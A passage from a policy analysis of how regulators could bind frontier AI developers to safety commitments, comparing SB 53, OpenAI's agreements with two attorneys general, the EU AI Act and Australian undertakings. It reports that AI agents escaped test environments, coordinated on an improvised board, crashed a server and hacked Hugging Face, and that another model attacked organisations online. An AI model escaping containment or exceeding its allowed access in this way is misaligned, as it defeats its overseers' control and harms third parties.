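In a more serious incident, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in September, in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that SB 53 did not cover the hack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called that a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

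There appears to be no public record of a penalty under SB 53 in its first year. This is weak evidence that developers complied, because so much of the reporting is confidential. California's attorney general seems to want stronger powers, and in December introduced a bill with a state senator to set "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026).

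### SB 53 compared with an undertaking

SB 53 is stronger than an Australian undertaking in some respects and weaker in others.

| | SB 53 | Undertaking to ASIC or APRA |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Every large frontier developer | Only a company that signs |
| Who decides the content | The developer, on topics the law lists | The company and the regulator |
| How the company changes it | It publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | It needs the regulator's consent |
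| Who can go to court | The attorney general | The regulator |
| Fine for a breach | Up to US$1 million per violation | None |
| Court order to comply | Not in the penalty clause | Available |

Suppose a developer's framework promises a two-week test before every release, and a competitor is about to launch a similar model. If the developer skips the test, it breaks SB 53 and may have to pay a fine. But if it first amends the framework to make the test optional, it could release the model the next day and publish its reasons within a month, having followed its framework throughout. Under an undertaking, the developer would have to keep its original promise until the regulator agreed to the change.

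Because developers write their own frameworks, a higher maximum fine would make them more careful to follow the frameworks but would also give them more reason to write vague ones. A regulator can refuse to accept an undertaking that is vaguely worded, though ASIC has not always done so.

Undertakings could complement SB 53, which already requires every large developer to have a framework. A regulator could use an undertaking to commit one developer to keep the most important parts of its framework unchanged for an agreed period. After a suspected violation, the threat of penalties would give the developer some reason to agree, although US$1 million is a small sum for a company of this size.

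### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the states' laws stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

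California was still working out how to implement SB 53 in November 2026, while proposals for a federal law continued. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that was stronger than an existing proposal, the Frontier Act, in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have pre-empted so much state law. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating a similar duty, a developer could again break its own framework without facing a penalty under state law.

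## Negotiated commitments that technology and AI companies have already given

Congress could override the state laws on frontier AI, but some promises about AI safety rest on much older law. In October 2025, OpenAI made such promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who in return agreed not to oppose its corporate restructuring. X, Meta and Google have also made enforceable promises, but about privacy and competition.

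### How OpenAI came to negotiate

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. It later created a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control, and in 2024 it proposed to end that control.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing OpenAI's recapitalization on 9 October 2024, after hearing news of it. Under state law she represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises charities that hold assets in his state, investigated for a year and a half.

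Under pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI changed its plan in 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. They then negotiated conditions with OpenAI. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said he had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI would prioritise safety and use its charitable assets for their intended purpose.

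Neither attorney general had to show that OpenAI had broken the law. They had leverage because an objection could have tied up the restructuring in court while OpenAI was trying to attract investors. Like APRA with ANZ, they could act on a concern about how an organisation was run.

But the attorneys general had this leverage because OpenAI began as a charity. Google and Anthropic have never been charities, so an attorney general would have no similar hold over them. The leverage was also strongest before the restructuring went through, because the attorneys general gave OpenAI most of what it wanted at the start. APRA, by contrast, can make ANZ hold extra capital until the bank has fixed its problems.

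### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding on 27 October 2025. The main safety promises are in paragraphs 8 to 11 of the text published by the California Department of Justice (2025).

Paragraph 8 says the new company's charter must require directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. OpenAI's directors therefore may not weigh shareholders' losses from delaying a model against the danger of releasing it, as directors of an ordinary company could.

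This duty is unusually strong, but it would not rule out every commercial argument. A director could sincerely believe that humanity will benefit more if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful competitors, and that staying ahead requires revenue. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it dropped its commitment to pause.

Paragraphs 9 to 11 protect the Safety and Security Committee. It must remain a committee of the Foundation's board, and its chair may not be a director of the company. The chair may attend all company board meetings as an observer and must receive the same information as the company's directors. The Foundation and the company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

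The committee can require safeguards and halt the release of a model, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A developer that judges its own tests could therefore still face a veto from people with no duty to its shareholders. But the committee does not have to use this power, and OpenAI would still have kept its promise if the committee approved every model it saw.

The memorandum does not mention OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It refers to "applicable risk thresholds" without defining them or limiting OpenAI's freedom to change them. The agreement therefore binds OpenAI to a process for making safety decisions but leaves the content of its safety policy to OpenAI.

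Delaware obtained almost the same commitments as conditions of a formal statement of no objection. One difference concerns the OpenAI Charter, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, another careful developer that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. According to Delaware's summary, the company must use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. California's memorandum says that the company will publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use". OpenAI could therefore argue that leaving the Charter on its website is enough to keep its promise to California.

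### Who could enforce the promises, and how

The memorandum resembles a contract more than an enforceable undertaking, because OpenAI makes promises and Bonta agrees in return not to object. It also cites no statute that lists the orders a court can make after a breach, as section 18A does for APRA.

Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI's employees, competitors and users are not parties, so they would have to persuade the Attorney General to act. The memorandum sets no penalty. Damages would be of little use because the state would struggle to show a financial loss. The most useful remedy would probably be a court order requiring OpenAI to keep its promises.

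Bonta's agreement not to object to the restructuring depends on OpenAI having given him accurate information and left out nothing material. If OpenAI misled him, he could also argue that he was free to challenge the restructuring itself. But by then investors would have bought shares in the new company, and a judge might be reluctant to undo the restructuring. Bonta also reserved all his other legal rights, including his powers over charities.

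In Delaware, Jennings could go to court on behalf of the nonprofit's beneficiaries. The case would ordinarily go to the Court of Chancery, which hears disputes over the state's corporations.

Some promises would be easy to enforce because a judge could settle a dispute over them by checking dates and a few documents. OpenAI had a year to find a second director who, like the committee's chair, would serve only on the Foundation's board. The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, or to a move out of California.

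The directors' duty on safety is much harder to enforce. Paragraph 8 states that the company's charter contains the duty. If the directors put profit first without changing the charter, they would breach it, but OpenAI could argue that it had kept its promise to California. Normally the company, or a shareholder acting on its behalf, sues directors for breaching their duties to the company. The Foundation is a shareholder, but most of its directors would be suing themselves. Jennings could perhaps sue the Foundation's directors for failing to protect the mission, though she would have to prove what they had considered in private.

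Paragraph 11 says that the committee "will continue to have" its authority, but then requires only that OpenAI give the Attorney General advance notice of any material change to it. OpenAI might read this as permission to weaken the committee after telling Bonta. Bonta could reply that giving notice does not excuse breaking the promise to maintain the committee's authority. An undertaking would avoid this dispute, because OpenAI could not vary it without consent.

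### Monitoring and duration

California monitors OpenAI mostly through meetings. Members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and the company's senior staff must be available every quarter. OpenAI must also provide timely information about its operations and publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission.

Unlike ANZ, OpenAI has no independent reviewer. Bonta may hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review the transactions that require 21 days' notice, such as a merger. He could not charge the Foundation for advice on whether OpenAI had tested a model properly.

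The memorandum has no end date, and neither side can terminate it without the other's written consent. In this respect it is stronger than the three-year undertaking that expired before Apollo Optical sold more faulty glasses. But the Foundation controls the company only while it holds special Class N shares. According to Bracy's *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), it could sell the rest of its stake, about 26 per cent, and still control the company's board. The Foundation's board decides whether to give up the Class N shares.

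### The first year

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had campaigned against OpenAI's plans, called the deal contrary to the charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original proposal. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business.

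Some evidence against Weissman's view emerged in May 2026, when Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said it had met no resistance. OpenAI has not disclosed which models these were or what worried the committee.

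In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) checked 20 OpenAI commitments against the public record. It confirmed that OpenAI was complying with five and rated it "presumed compliant" with eight more, mostly because nothing suggested otherwise. It considered three potentially breached and one only partly met, and could not yet judge the other three. The coalition found no definite breach, but it had no inside access and had campaigned against the deal.

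| Promise | What would clearly break it | Public evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission in safety decisions | Removing the duty from the charter | The duty remains, but critics doubt that directors follow it |
| The safety committee can halt releases | Abolishing the power | The committee formally requested two delays |
| A contract gives the committee an approval right | Failing to sign it | OpenAI has not published the contract |
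| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | Missing the October deadline | Paul Christiano joined in September |
| The company reports publicly every year | Publishing no report | No report by early September |
| OpenAI meets the Attorney General's office regularly | Refusing to meet | None |

Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics of the company, points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. This overlap weakens another promise, which requires the company to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs. The Foundation's board decides if the two disagree, but most of its members would be requesting help from a board they also sit on. Not For Private Gain also found no sign that the safety committee had any staff of its own.

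The hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 was a much harder test of the agreement. By May, agents running on OpenAI's unreleased models had found a way out of their test environment and were exchanging messages on an improvised board. On 27 June, OpenAI's security staff linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI fixed it and resumed testing three days later, and the agents then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible.

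OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier warnings. The committee may also have lacked clear authority to intervene. It oversees development as well as deployment, but the only drastic step named in the memorandum is halting a release, and OpenAI had not released these models. To prevent such an incident, an undertaking would need to cover testing and internal use, and specify which incidents the developer must report to its safety committee.

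### California goes to court

Bonta opened an investigation into the hack and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September 2026. On 16 November he sued the Foundation and the company. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he alleges OpenAI repeatedly obstructed the investigation and answered the subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages. If that is true, California did not get the information it wanted about a serious safety failure, despite a promise of regular meetings and timely information.

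The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings the case under the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, not as a dispute under the memorandum. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how closely it watched them. It also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

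The choice of law makes sense because the memorandum contains no promise to monitor agents during tests and no penalty, whereas the state can seek civil penalties for unfair competition.

The suit also gives OpenAI's voluntary safety policy some legal weight. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI failed to do the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework calls for. If the court agrees that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading, other developers will have reason to make sure their policies match their conduct, though they could also reduce their legal risk by promising less.

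California is asking for US$2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total will depend on how the court counts violations. If it treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both defendants, they would owe US$400,000. If it instead counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that the agents took against Hugging Face, they would owe US$88 million. The state also wants an injunction, which could change OpenAI's testing more than the memorandum has. The court has not yet ruled on these claims.

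Even before the suit, a coalition wanted Bonta to revisit the agreement. In a request published by the Economic Security Project, it asked him to assess, before OpenAI sells shares to the public, whether the Foundation's governance and its compliance with the memorandum were protecting the charity. That sale may be California's next chance to bargain. If the sale required a change to the Foundation's special shares, OpenAI would have to give notice, and Bonta would have 21 days to prepare an objection.

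### X's promise to the Irish High Court

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises X, the social network, for the whole European Union because X has its European base in Dublin. In 2024 X began using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI. The Commission was concerned that X had started before giving users a proper way to opt out.

In August 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission used an emergency power for the first time, because an ordinary privacy investigation can take years and X would have finished training Grok long before it ended. Section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act lets the Commission ask the High Court to suspend the use of personal data when people's rights need urgent protection. Within days, X undertook to stop training Grok on posts by European users that it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. In September X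 agreed to make the undertaking permanent, and the court struck out the case.

X gave this promise to the court itself, so breaking it would immediately be contempt of court, unlike breaking an Australian undertaking. X's undertaking therefore has the strongest and fastest consequences of the four agreements. Speed matters because a developer can train a model in a few months.

However, the promise covers less than three months of posts and left open what would happen to any model already trained on them. Outsiders have no obvious way to check what is in Grok's training data, and the Commission did not announce an independent reviewer.

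The undertaking did not settle whether X could lawfully train on other posts. In April 2025 the Commission opened a formal inquiry into that question, which could lead to a fine of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. In February 2026 it opened another, into sexualised images of real people, including children, that users had made with Grok. The 2024 undertaking did not cover such images.

### Meta's payments to Australian Facebook users

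Meta's undertaking to the Australian Information Commissioner, the country's privacy regulator, concerns events from about ten years before the company signed it. A personality quiz called This Is Your Digital Life collected data about the people who installed it and their Facebook friends. Only 53 people in Australia installed it, but the regulator said this exposed the data of about 311,000 Australians to possible use by Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

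The regulator sued in March 2020. The Federal Court could have imposed a penalty of up to A$1.7 million for each serious or repeated breach, which gave Meta a strong reason to settle. In December 2024 Meta agreed to pay A$50 million into a compensation scheme, without admitting liability, and the regulator dropped the case.

Meta had to appoint an outside administrator, and chose the accounting firm KPMG. People could claim for a specific loss or for feeling concern or embarrassment. KPMG took claims from the end of June to the end of December 2025. If everyone affected had claimed an equal share, each would have received about A$160. Any money left over goes to the Australian government, so Meta gains nothing if few people claim.

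A payment scheme is easy to monitor because the administrator can account for every dollar. If Meta failed to pay, the regulator could ask the Federal Court for the same kinds of orders APRA can seek against a bank. But the undertaking does almost nothing to change how Meta handles data now. A developer might use a similar undertaking to compensate victims of an incident such as the Hugging Face hack, but not to prevent one.

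### Google's penalty and undertaking

Google's agreement with the ACCC in August 2025 dealt separately with its past and future conduct. Between December 2019 and March 2021, Google had shared advertising revenue with Telstra and Optus, Australia's two largest phone companies. In return, they installed only Google's search engine on the Android phones they sold. The ACCC took Google to the Federal Court, and Google admitted that these deals were likely to have substantially lessened competition. Google and the ACCC jointly asked the court to impose a A$55 million penalty.

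Google also gave the ACCC an undertaking about its wider contracts with phone makers and phone companies, which the court case had not covered. Although Google did not accept all of the ACCC's concerns about these contracts, it promised to remove certain terms that made Google the default search engine or restricted the installation of other search engines. Three of the phone companies, Telstra, Optus and TPG, had already given the ACCC their own undertakings in 2024.

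This arrangement avoids most of Hayne's objection to undertakings. Google admitted a contravention and faced a penalty in open court, and the undertaking added promises about conduct that the court case did not cover. If a frontier developer breached SB 53, a regulator could likewise sue it for breaking its framework and accept an undertaking to run better tests.

The ACCC can also check the promise fairly easily, because Google's contracts are in writing and phone makers have copies. Rival search companies have a reason to complain if Google reintroduces the old terms.

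### Safety promises and settlements for past conduct

No settlement that an AI developer reached with a regulator in 2026 appears to concern the safety of its models. OpenAI has settled with the US Department of Justice, but the *Settlement Agreement* concerns whether the company discriminated by citizenship when recruiting for jobs linked to applications for permanent residence. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, but it has not announced a settlement with either.

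Of the four agreements, only OpenAI's is about the future safety of AI models. Meta's compensates people for an old privacy failure. Google's combines a penalty for past conduct with promises about future competition. X's restricts how X trains an AI model, but it protects the people who wrote the posts, and X could have complied with it while training a model of any capability.

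## The European Commission's power to make an AI developer's offered commitments binding

Under Article 93(3) of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can issue a decision that makes safety commitments offered by the developer of a frontier model binding. This power does not depend on a company's history, whereas California and Delaware could bargain with OpenAI because it began as a charity. Among laws on frontier AI, this provision is the closest to an Australian undertaking, but the Commission has not yet used it.

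### From a dialogue to a decision

The power covers providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Such a risk comes from the most advanced capabilities and could do serious harm across the EU, for example to public health or safety. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

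Under the current text of the AI Act, given in the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask an AI model's provider to comply with the Act's rules on documentation, copyright and legal representatives, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making a request, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider then offers to take measures against a systemic risk, the Commission may make the offer binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

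The Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". It does not have to find a breach of the Act, so its trigger is closer to APRA's than to ASIC's. The paragraph on commitments does not mention an evaluation, so a developer could perhaps offer commitments before one. But the Commission has less leverage at that stage because it cannot yet demand measures.

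The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows the Commission to demand the same access to a model that the developer's employees have, including its weights, when it carries out an evaluation. The Commission may also make the developer switch off logs of the testers' activity. It appoints any outside experts itself, after considering their contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Australian promisors, by contrast, usually choose their own reviewers.

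Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares Article 93(3) of the AI Act to the commitments procedure in EU competition law. In a 2010 competition case about the Russian diamond producer Alrosa, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company may offer more than the Commission could have ordered, because it does so knowingly. If the Court took the same view of the AI Act, a developer could bind itself to stricter safeguards than the Act requires.

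The Commission can make commitments binding only if they are to "implement mitigation measures". A promise to add safeguards before releasing a model clearly qualifies. A promise to run a test or publish a report might not, because neither reduces the risk unless somebody acts on the findings. The developer could avoid this problem by promising to withhold the model until it passes the test.

### The first months of enforcement

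The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left Article 93 unchanged. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions.

The Commission then turned to that summer's hacks, which included OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face. Anthropic had also disclosed that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. It later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

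Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. No public record shows a structured dialogue with any developer or a decision under Article 93(3).

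Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and both companies were testing their models when the hacks happened. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. This dispute will affect any negotiation, because a developer that believes its internal tests are exempt has little reason to offer commitments about them.

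The Commission does have two advantages in such a negotiation. If a model poses an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can block the model's release before opening formal proceedings. A developer also gains little by dragging out the talks, a tactic some employers used with Australia's Fair Work Ombudsman. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

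### What signing the code of practice changes

Most large developers have already made safety commitments to the EU by signing the general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk.

A company that signs the chapter must write a safety framework, much like a frontier safety policy, and give the Commission a full copy. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), it must also say who is responsible for overseeing, managing and monitoring risks, and for checking that the system works. ANZ similarly had to tell APRA which executives were accountable for its remedial work.

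By August 2025, the companies that had signed the whole code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Signing the code mainly makes it easier for a company to show that it is obeying the law. Article 55 of the Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A signatory can point to the code as evidence that it complies. A company that has not signed must show compliance another way, and can expect more questions from the Commission.

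The code's commitments are not binding in the way that commitments under Article 93(3) would be. The Commission has issued no decision ordering a signatory to keep them, and the Act sets no fine for breaking the code itself. If a signatory skipped a test described in its framework, the Commission would have to show that the signatory had breached Article 55, and the signatory could reply that it had reduced the risk by other means.

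A signatory can also change its framework without the Commission's permission, though it must send the Commission the new version within five business days. The Commission therefore learns of a weaker threshold sooner than California might, but it can't block the change. It could gain that power by making the threshold part of a decision under Article 93(3).

### A gap in the fines

The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a model provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, compared with US$1 million per violation in California. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, and must have done one of four things:

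- infringed the Act;
- failed to provide documents or information, or provided misleading information;
- failed to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93";
- refused access to a model for an evaluation.

Breaking a binding commitment is not on the list of conduct that can be fined. The Commission could argue that a commitment counts as a requested measure, since Article 93 covers both and a binding decision would mean little if a company could ignore it without penalty. The procedural regulation gives this argument some support because it mentions "measures requested pursuant to Article 93(3)", a paragraph that deals only with commitments.

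The developer could reply that it offered the measure and the Commission never requested it. It could add that the same sentence of the regulation mentions binding commitments separately, which suggests that they differ from requested measures. This reading seems to fit the wording better, and courts are reluctant to uphold a fine without a clear legal basis.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, makes the gap more obvious. It created a separate power to make commitments about AI systems binding, including chatbots and other products that a company builds on its own model. The new Article 75c expressly allows fines for breaking these commitments. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover until the company complies. OpenAI would therefore face a clear penalty for breaking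 a commitment about ChatGPT, but perhaps not for breaking one about the underlying model.

The new power covers commitments to comply with the Act's rules, and most of those rules for AI systems have little to do with dangerous capabilities, so it is no substitute for Article 93(3). The detailed procedure was still a draft in November 2026, when the Future of Life Institute commented on it in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*.

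The Commission could still punish a developer that broke a commitment about a model. It could try to prove that the developer had also breached Article 55, or it could reopen the case, formally request the promised measure, and fine the developer if it refused. Either route would take time, and the developer might have released the model by then.

When the Commission sets a fine for some other infringement, it must take the developer's commitments into account. The Act does not specify whether making a commitment should reduce the fine or breaking one should increase it.

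### Microsoft's missing browser screen

The Commission has used a similar power in competition law for much longer, and the Microsoft case shows how easily it can miss a breach. The Commission was concerned that Microsoft was using Windows to favour its own web browser, Internet Explorer. Microsoft promised that for five years it would show European Windows users a screen offering a choice of browsers, and the Commission made that promise binding in December 2009.

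In May 2011 the screen stopped appearing for people whose version of Windows 7 included a new update. About 15 million users missed it before Microsoft fixed the problem in July 2012. Microsoft blamed a technical error and said that when it sent the Commission a compliance report in December 2011, it believed the screen was reaching every computer it should.

The Commission had relied on Microsoft's own reports. The Commission or any of Microsoft's rivals could have found the breach by installing the update on one computer. It would be much harder for them to find out that a frontier developer had skipped a test.

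In March 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, about €37 for each user who missed the screen. It was the first time the Commission had fined a company for breaking commitments of this kind. The fine was about 1 per cent of Microsoft's annual revenue, so the AI Act's limit of 3 per cent would have allowed a larger one.

The Commission was able to act within eight months of the problem coming to light because EU competition law expressly allows fines for broken commitments. It only had to show that the screen was missing, not that Microsoft's original conduct was illegal. Under the AI Act, the Commission might also have to prove the underlying infringement because of the gap in Article 101.

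An Australian court would have struggled to order Microsoft to pay a comparable amount, because Internet Explorer was free and the company's gain from the breach would have been hard to calculate.

### Commitments under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also lets the Commission make commitments binding. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking them.

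The first case was about TikTok Lite, an app that TikTok launched in France and Spain in April 2024. Users earned points for activities such as watching videos, and could exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. The Commission was concerned that TikTok had not properly assessed whether this would be addictive, especially for children. It opened proceedings on 22 April and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later.

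In August the Commission bound TikTok to its commitments to withdraw the rewards program from the EU and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal. The case took 105 days. The ACCC lacked a term like the second commitment when the supermarkets combined two fuel discounts. Compliance was also easy to monitor, since anyone could open the app and see whether the rewards had returned.

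AliExpress, an online marketplace, made much broader commitments, and the Commission took 15 months to reach a decision. In June 2025 the Commission bound the company to promises about detecting illegal products, identifying sellers, handling complaints and giving researchers data. An independent trustee monitors whether AliExpress keeps them, which addresses the weakness in the Microsoft case.

On the same day, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that AliExpress had broken the law by failing to properly assess and limit the risks from illegal products. The Commission accepted commitments on some issues while pursuing a penalty on another, much as the ACCC obtained both a penalty and an undertaking from Google.

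### Compared with an Australian undertaking

| | Article 93(3) | Australian undertaking |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Commitments offered in a dialogue about a systemic risk | A suspected contravention for ASIC, or a matter within the regulator's functions for APRA and the ACCC |
| Who acts on a breach | The Commission, subject to appeal | A court, if the regulator applies |
| Fine for a breach | Unclear | None under the ASIC, APRA and ACCC powers |
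| Changing the terms | No procedure in the Act | The promisor needs the regulator's consent |
| Publication | Not required by Article 93 | ASIC and the ACCC keep public registers |

In Europe, too, a developer would probably need the regulator's consent to change its commitments, because they would be part of a Commission decision, which only the Commission could amend.

The Commission also has more freedom than an Australian regulator to ask for new terms. It can reopen closed proceedings if the developer breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. An Australian regulator can't tighten an undertaking unless the promisor agrees. This matters in frontier AI because safeguards that seemed adequate when a developer offered them might fail a few months later, once users have found new ways around them.

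Outsiders might learn less about the commitments than they would in Australia. The AI Office must publish its decisions on commitments about AI systems, including the company's name and the main content, but Article 93 doesn't require this for commitments about models. The Commission would probably announce a decision anyway, as it did with TikTok and AliExpress, but it could leave out details that a rival or an outside tester would need to spot a breach.

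The AI Act also does not require the Commission to consult anyone before it accepts a developer's commitments. In competition cases, by contrast, the Commission must publish a summary of the offer and allow at least a month for comments. Microsoft had first proposed to list the browsers alphabetically by maker, which put Apple's first, but agreed to show the leading browsers in random order after rivals objected.

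## Which regulators could accept an undertaking from a frontier developer, and with what leverage

The European Commission has to wait for a developer to offer commitments, and no Australian regulator can force a company to sign an undertaking. A regulator therefore needs the legal power to accept a promise and some way of making the developer want to give it. A simple argument suggests that the second will usually be missing:

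1. Companies sign undertakings to avoid something worse.
2. A frontier developer that has broken no law faces nothing worse.
3. So it will not sign an undertaking that costs it much.

### How well the argument holds up

The first premise fits most of the Australian cases, but it leaves out companies that sign to get something they want. The ACCC accepts undertakings from companies that want to merge, and those companies have usually broken no law. Similarly, OpenAI made its promises to two attorneys general because it wanted to restructure.

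The second premise is wrong about some regulators. APRA made ANZ hold extra capital without alleging that it had broken the law, so a company can have a lot to lose even when it has obeyed the law. But APRA could do this only because Parliament had given it strong powers over banks, which it can use without a breach.

A regulator with a contravention trigger, such as ASIC under its own policy, must wait until it suspects a breach, but by then it can usually threaten to sue. A regulator with a function trigger can accept an undertaking earlier, but may have nothing to threaten the developer with. If a legislature copied section 18A of the Banking Act for an AI regulator without APRA's other powers, the regulator could accept undertakings, but developers would have little reason to offer them.

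The second premise is also becoming less relevant, because developers now have more laws to break, such as SB 53 in California.

A regulator would need leverage even over a cautious developer. Such a developer may be willing to slow down but still refuse an undertaking, because it would lose the right to change its mind. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic is delaying its next model and moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens who had already moved. These steps are expensive, and no regulator demanded them. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls them experiments and not permanent commitments.

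### Australia's existing regulators

The ACCC could accept an undertaking from a frontier developer today. It enforces the ban on misleading conduct in business, which could cover a developer's claim that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities. Under Australian consumer law, a promise about the future is misleading if the company had no reasonable grounds for making it, and the company has to produce evidence that it did. The maximum penalty for a company that makes false claims about its products is at least A$50 million.

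This gives the ACCC real leverage over a developer that advertises its safety and then neglects it, but almost none over one that makes no safety claims. The undertaking's terms would also need some connection with the misleading claims. A promise to stop describing a model as tested until the tests are complete would clearly qualify, but a promise to pause training might not.

The Australian Information Commissioner can accept undertakings about privacy, as it did from Meta, and can seek penalties as large as those the ACCC can seek. It could restrict the personal data a developer trains on, or act if an AI agent broke into a database of patient records. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would normally be outside its remit.

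The eSafety Commissioner, who regulates harmful online content, can also accept undertakings and seek penalties. Unlike the other two, the Commissioner can order app stores to stop offering a service's app if the service repeatedly ignores orders to remove the worst illegal material, such as child sexual abuse images. This power could matter to a company whose chatbot produces such images, but it does not cover most of the dangers in frontier safety policies.

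Australia also has an AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in November 2025. It tests AI models and advises other agencies, but has no power to accept an undertaking or penalise a developer. It could still help a regulator that has those powers, such as the ACCC, whose staff are not experts in testing models for dangerous capabilities.

### The Regulatory Powers Act and the planned AI law

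Parliament could use an existing kind of undertaking for AI. The Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014 contains standard enforcement tools, including civil penalties, injunctions and enforceable undertakings. These take effect only when another statute applies them to particular rules, as the Privacy Act and the Online Safety Act do.

Under Part 6, a regulator may accept an undertaking to do something, or to stop doing something, in order to comply with a rule that another statute has made enforceable. It may also accept an undertaking aimed at making a future contravention unlikely. The rules on variation and court orders are much like those in section 18A.

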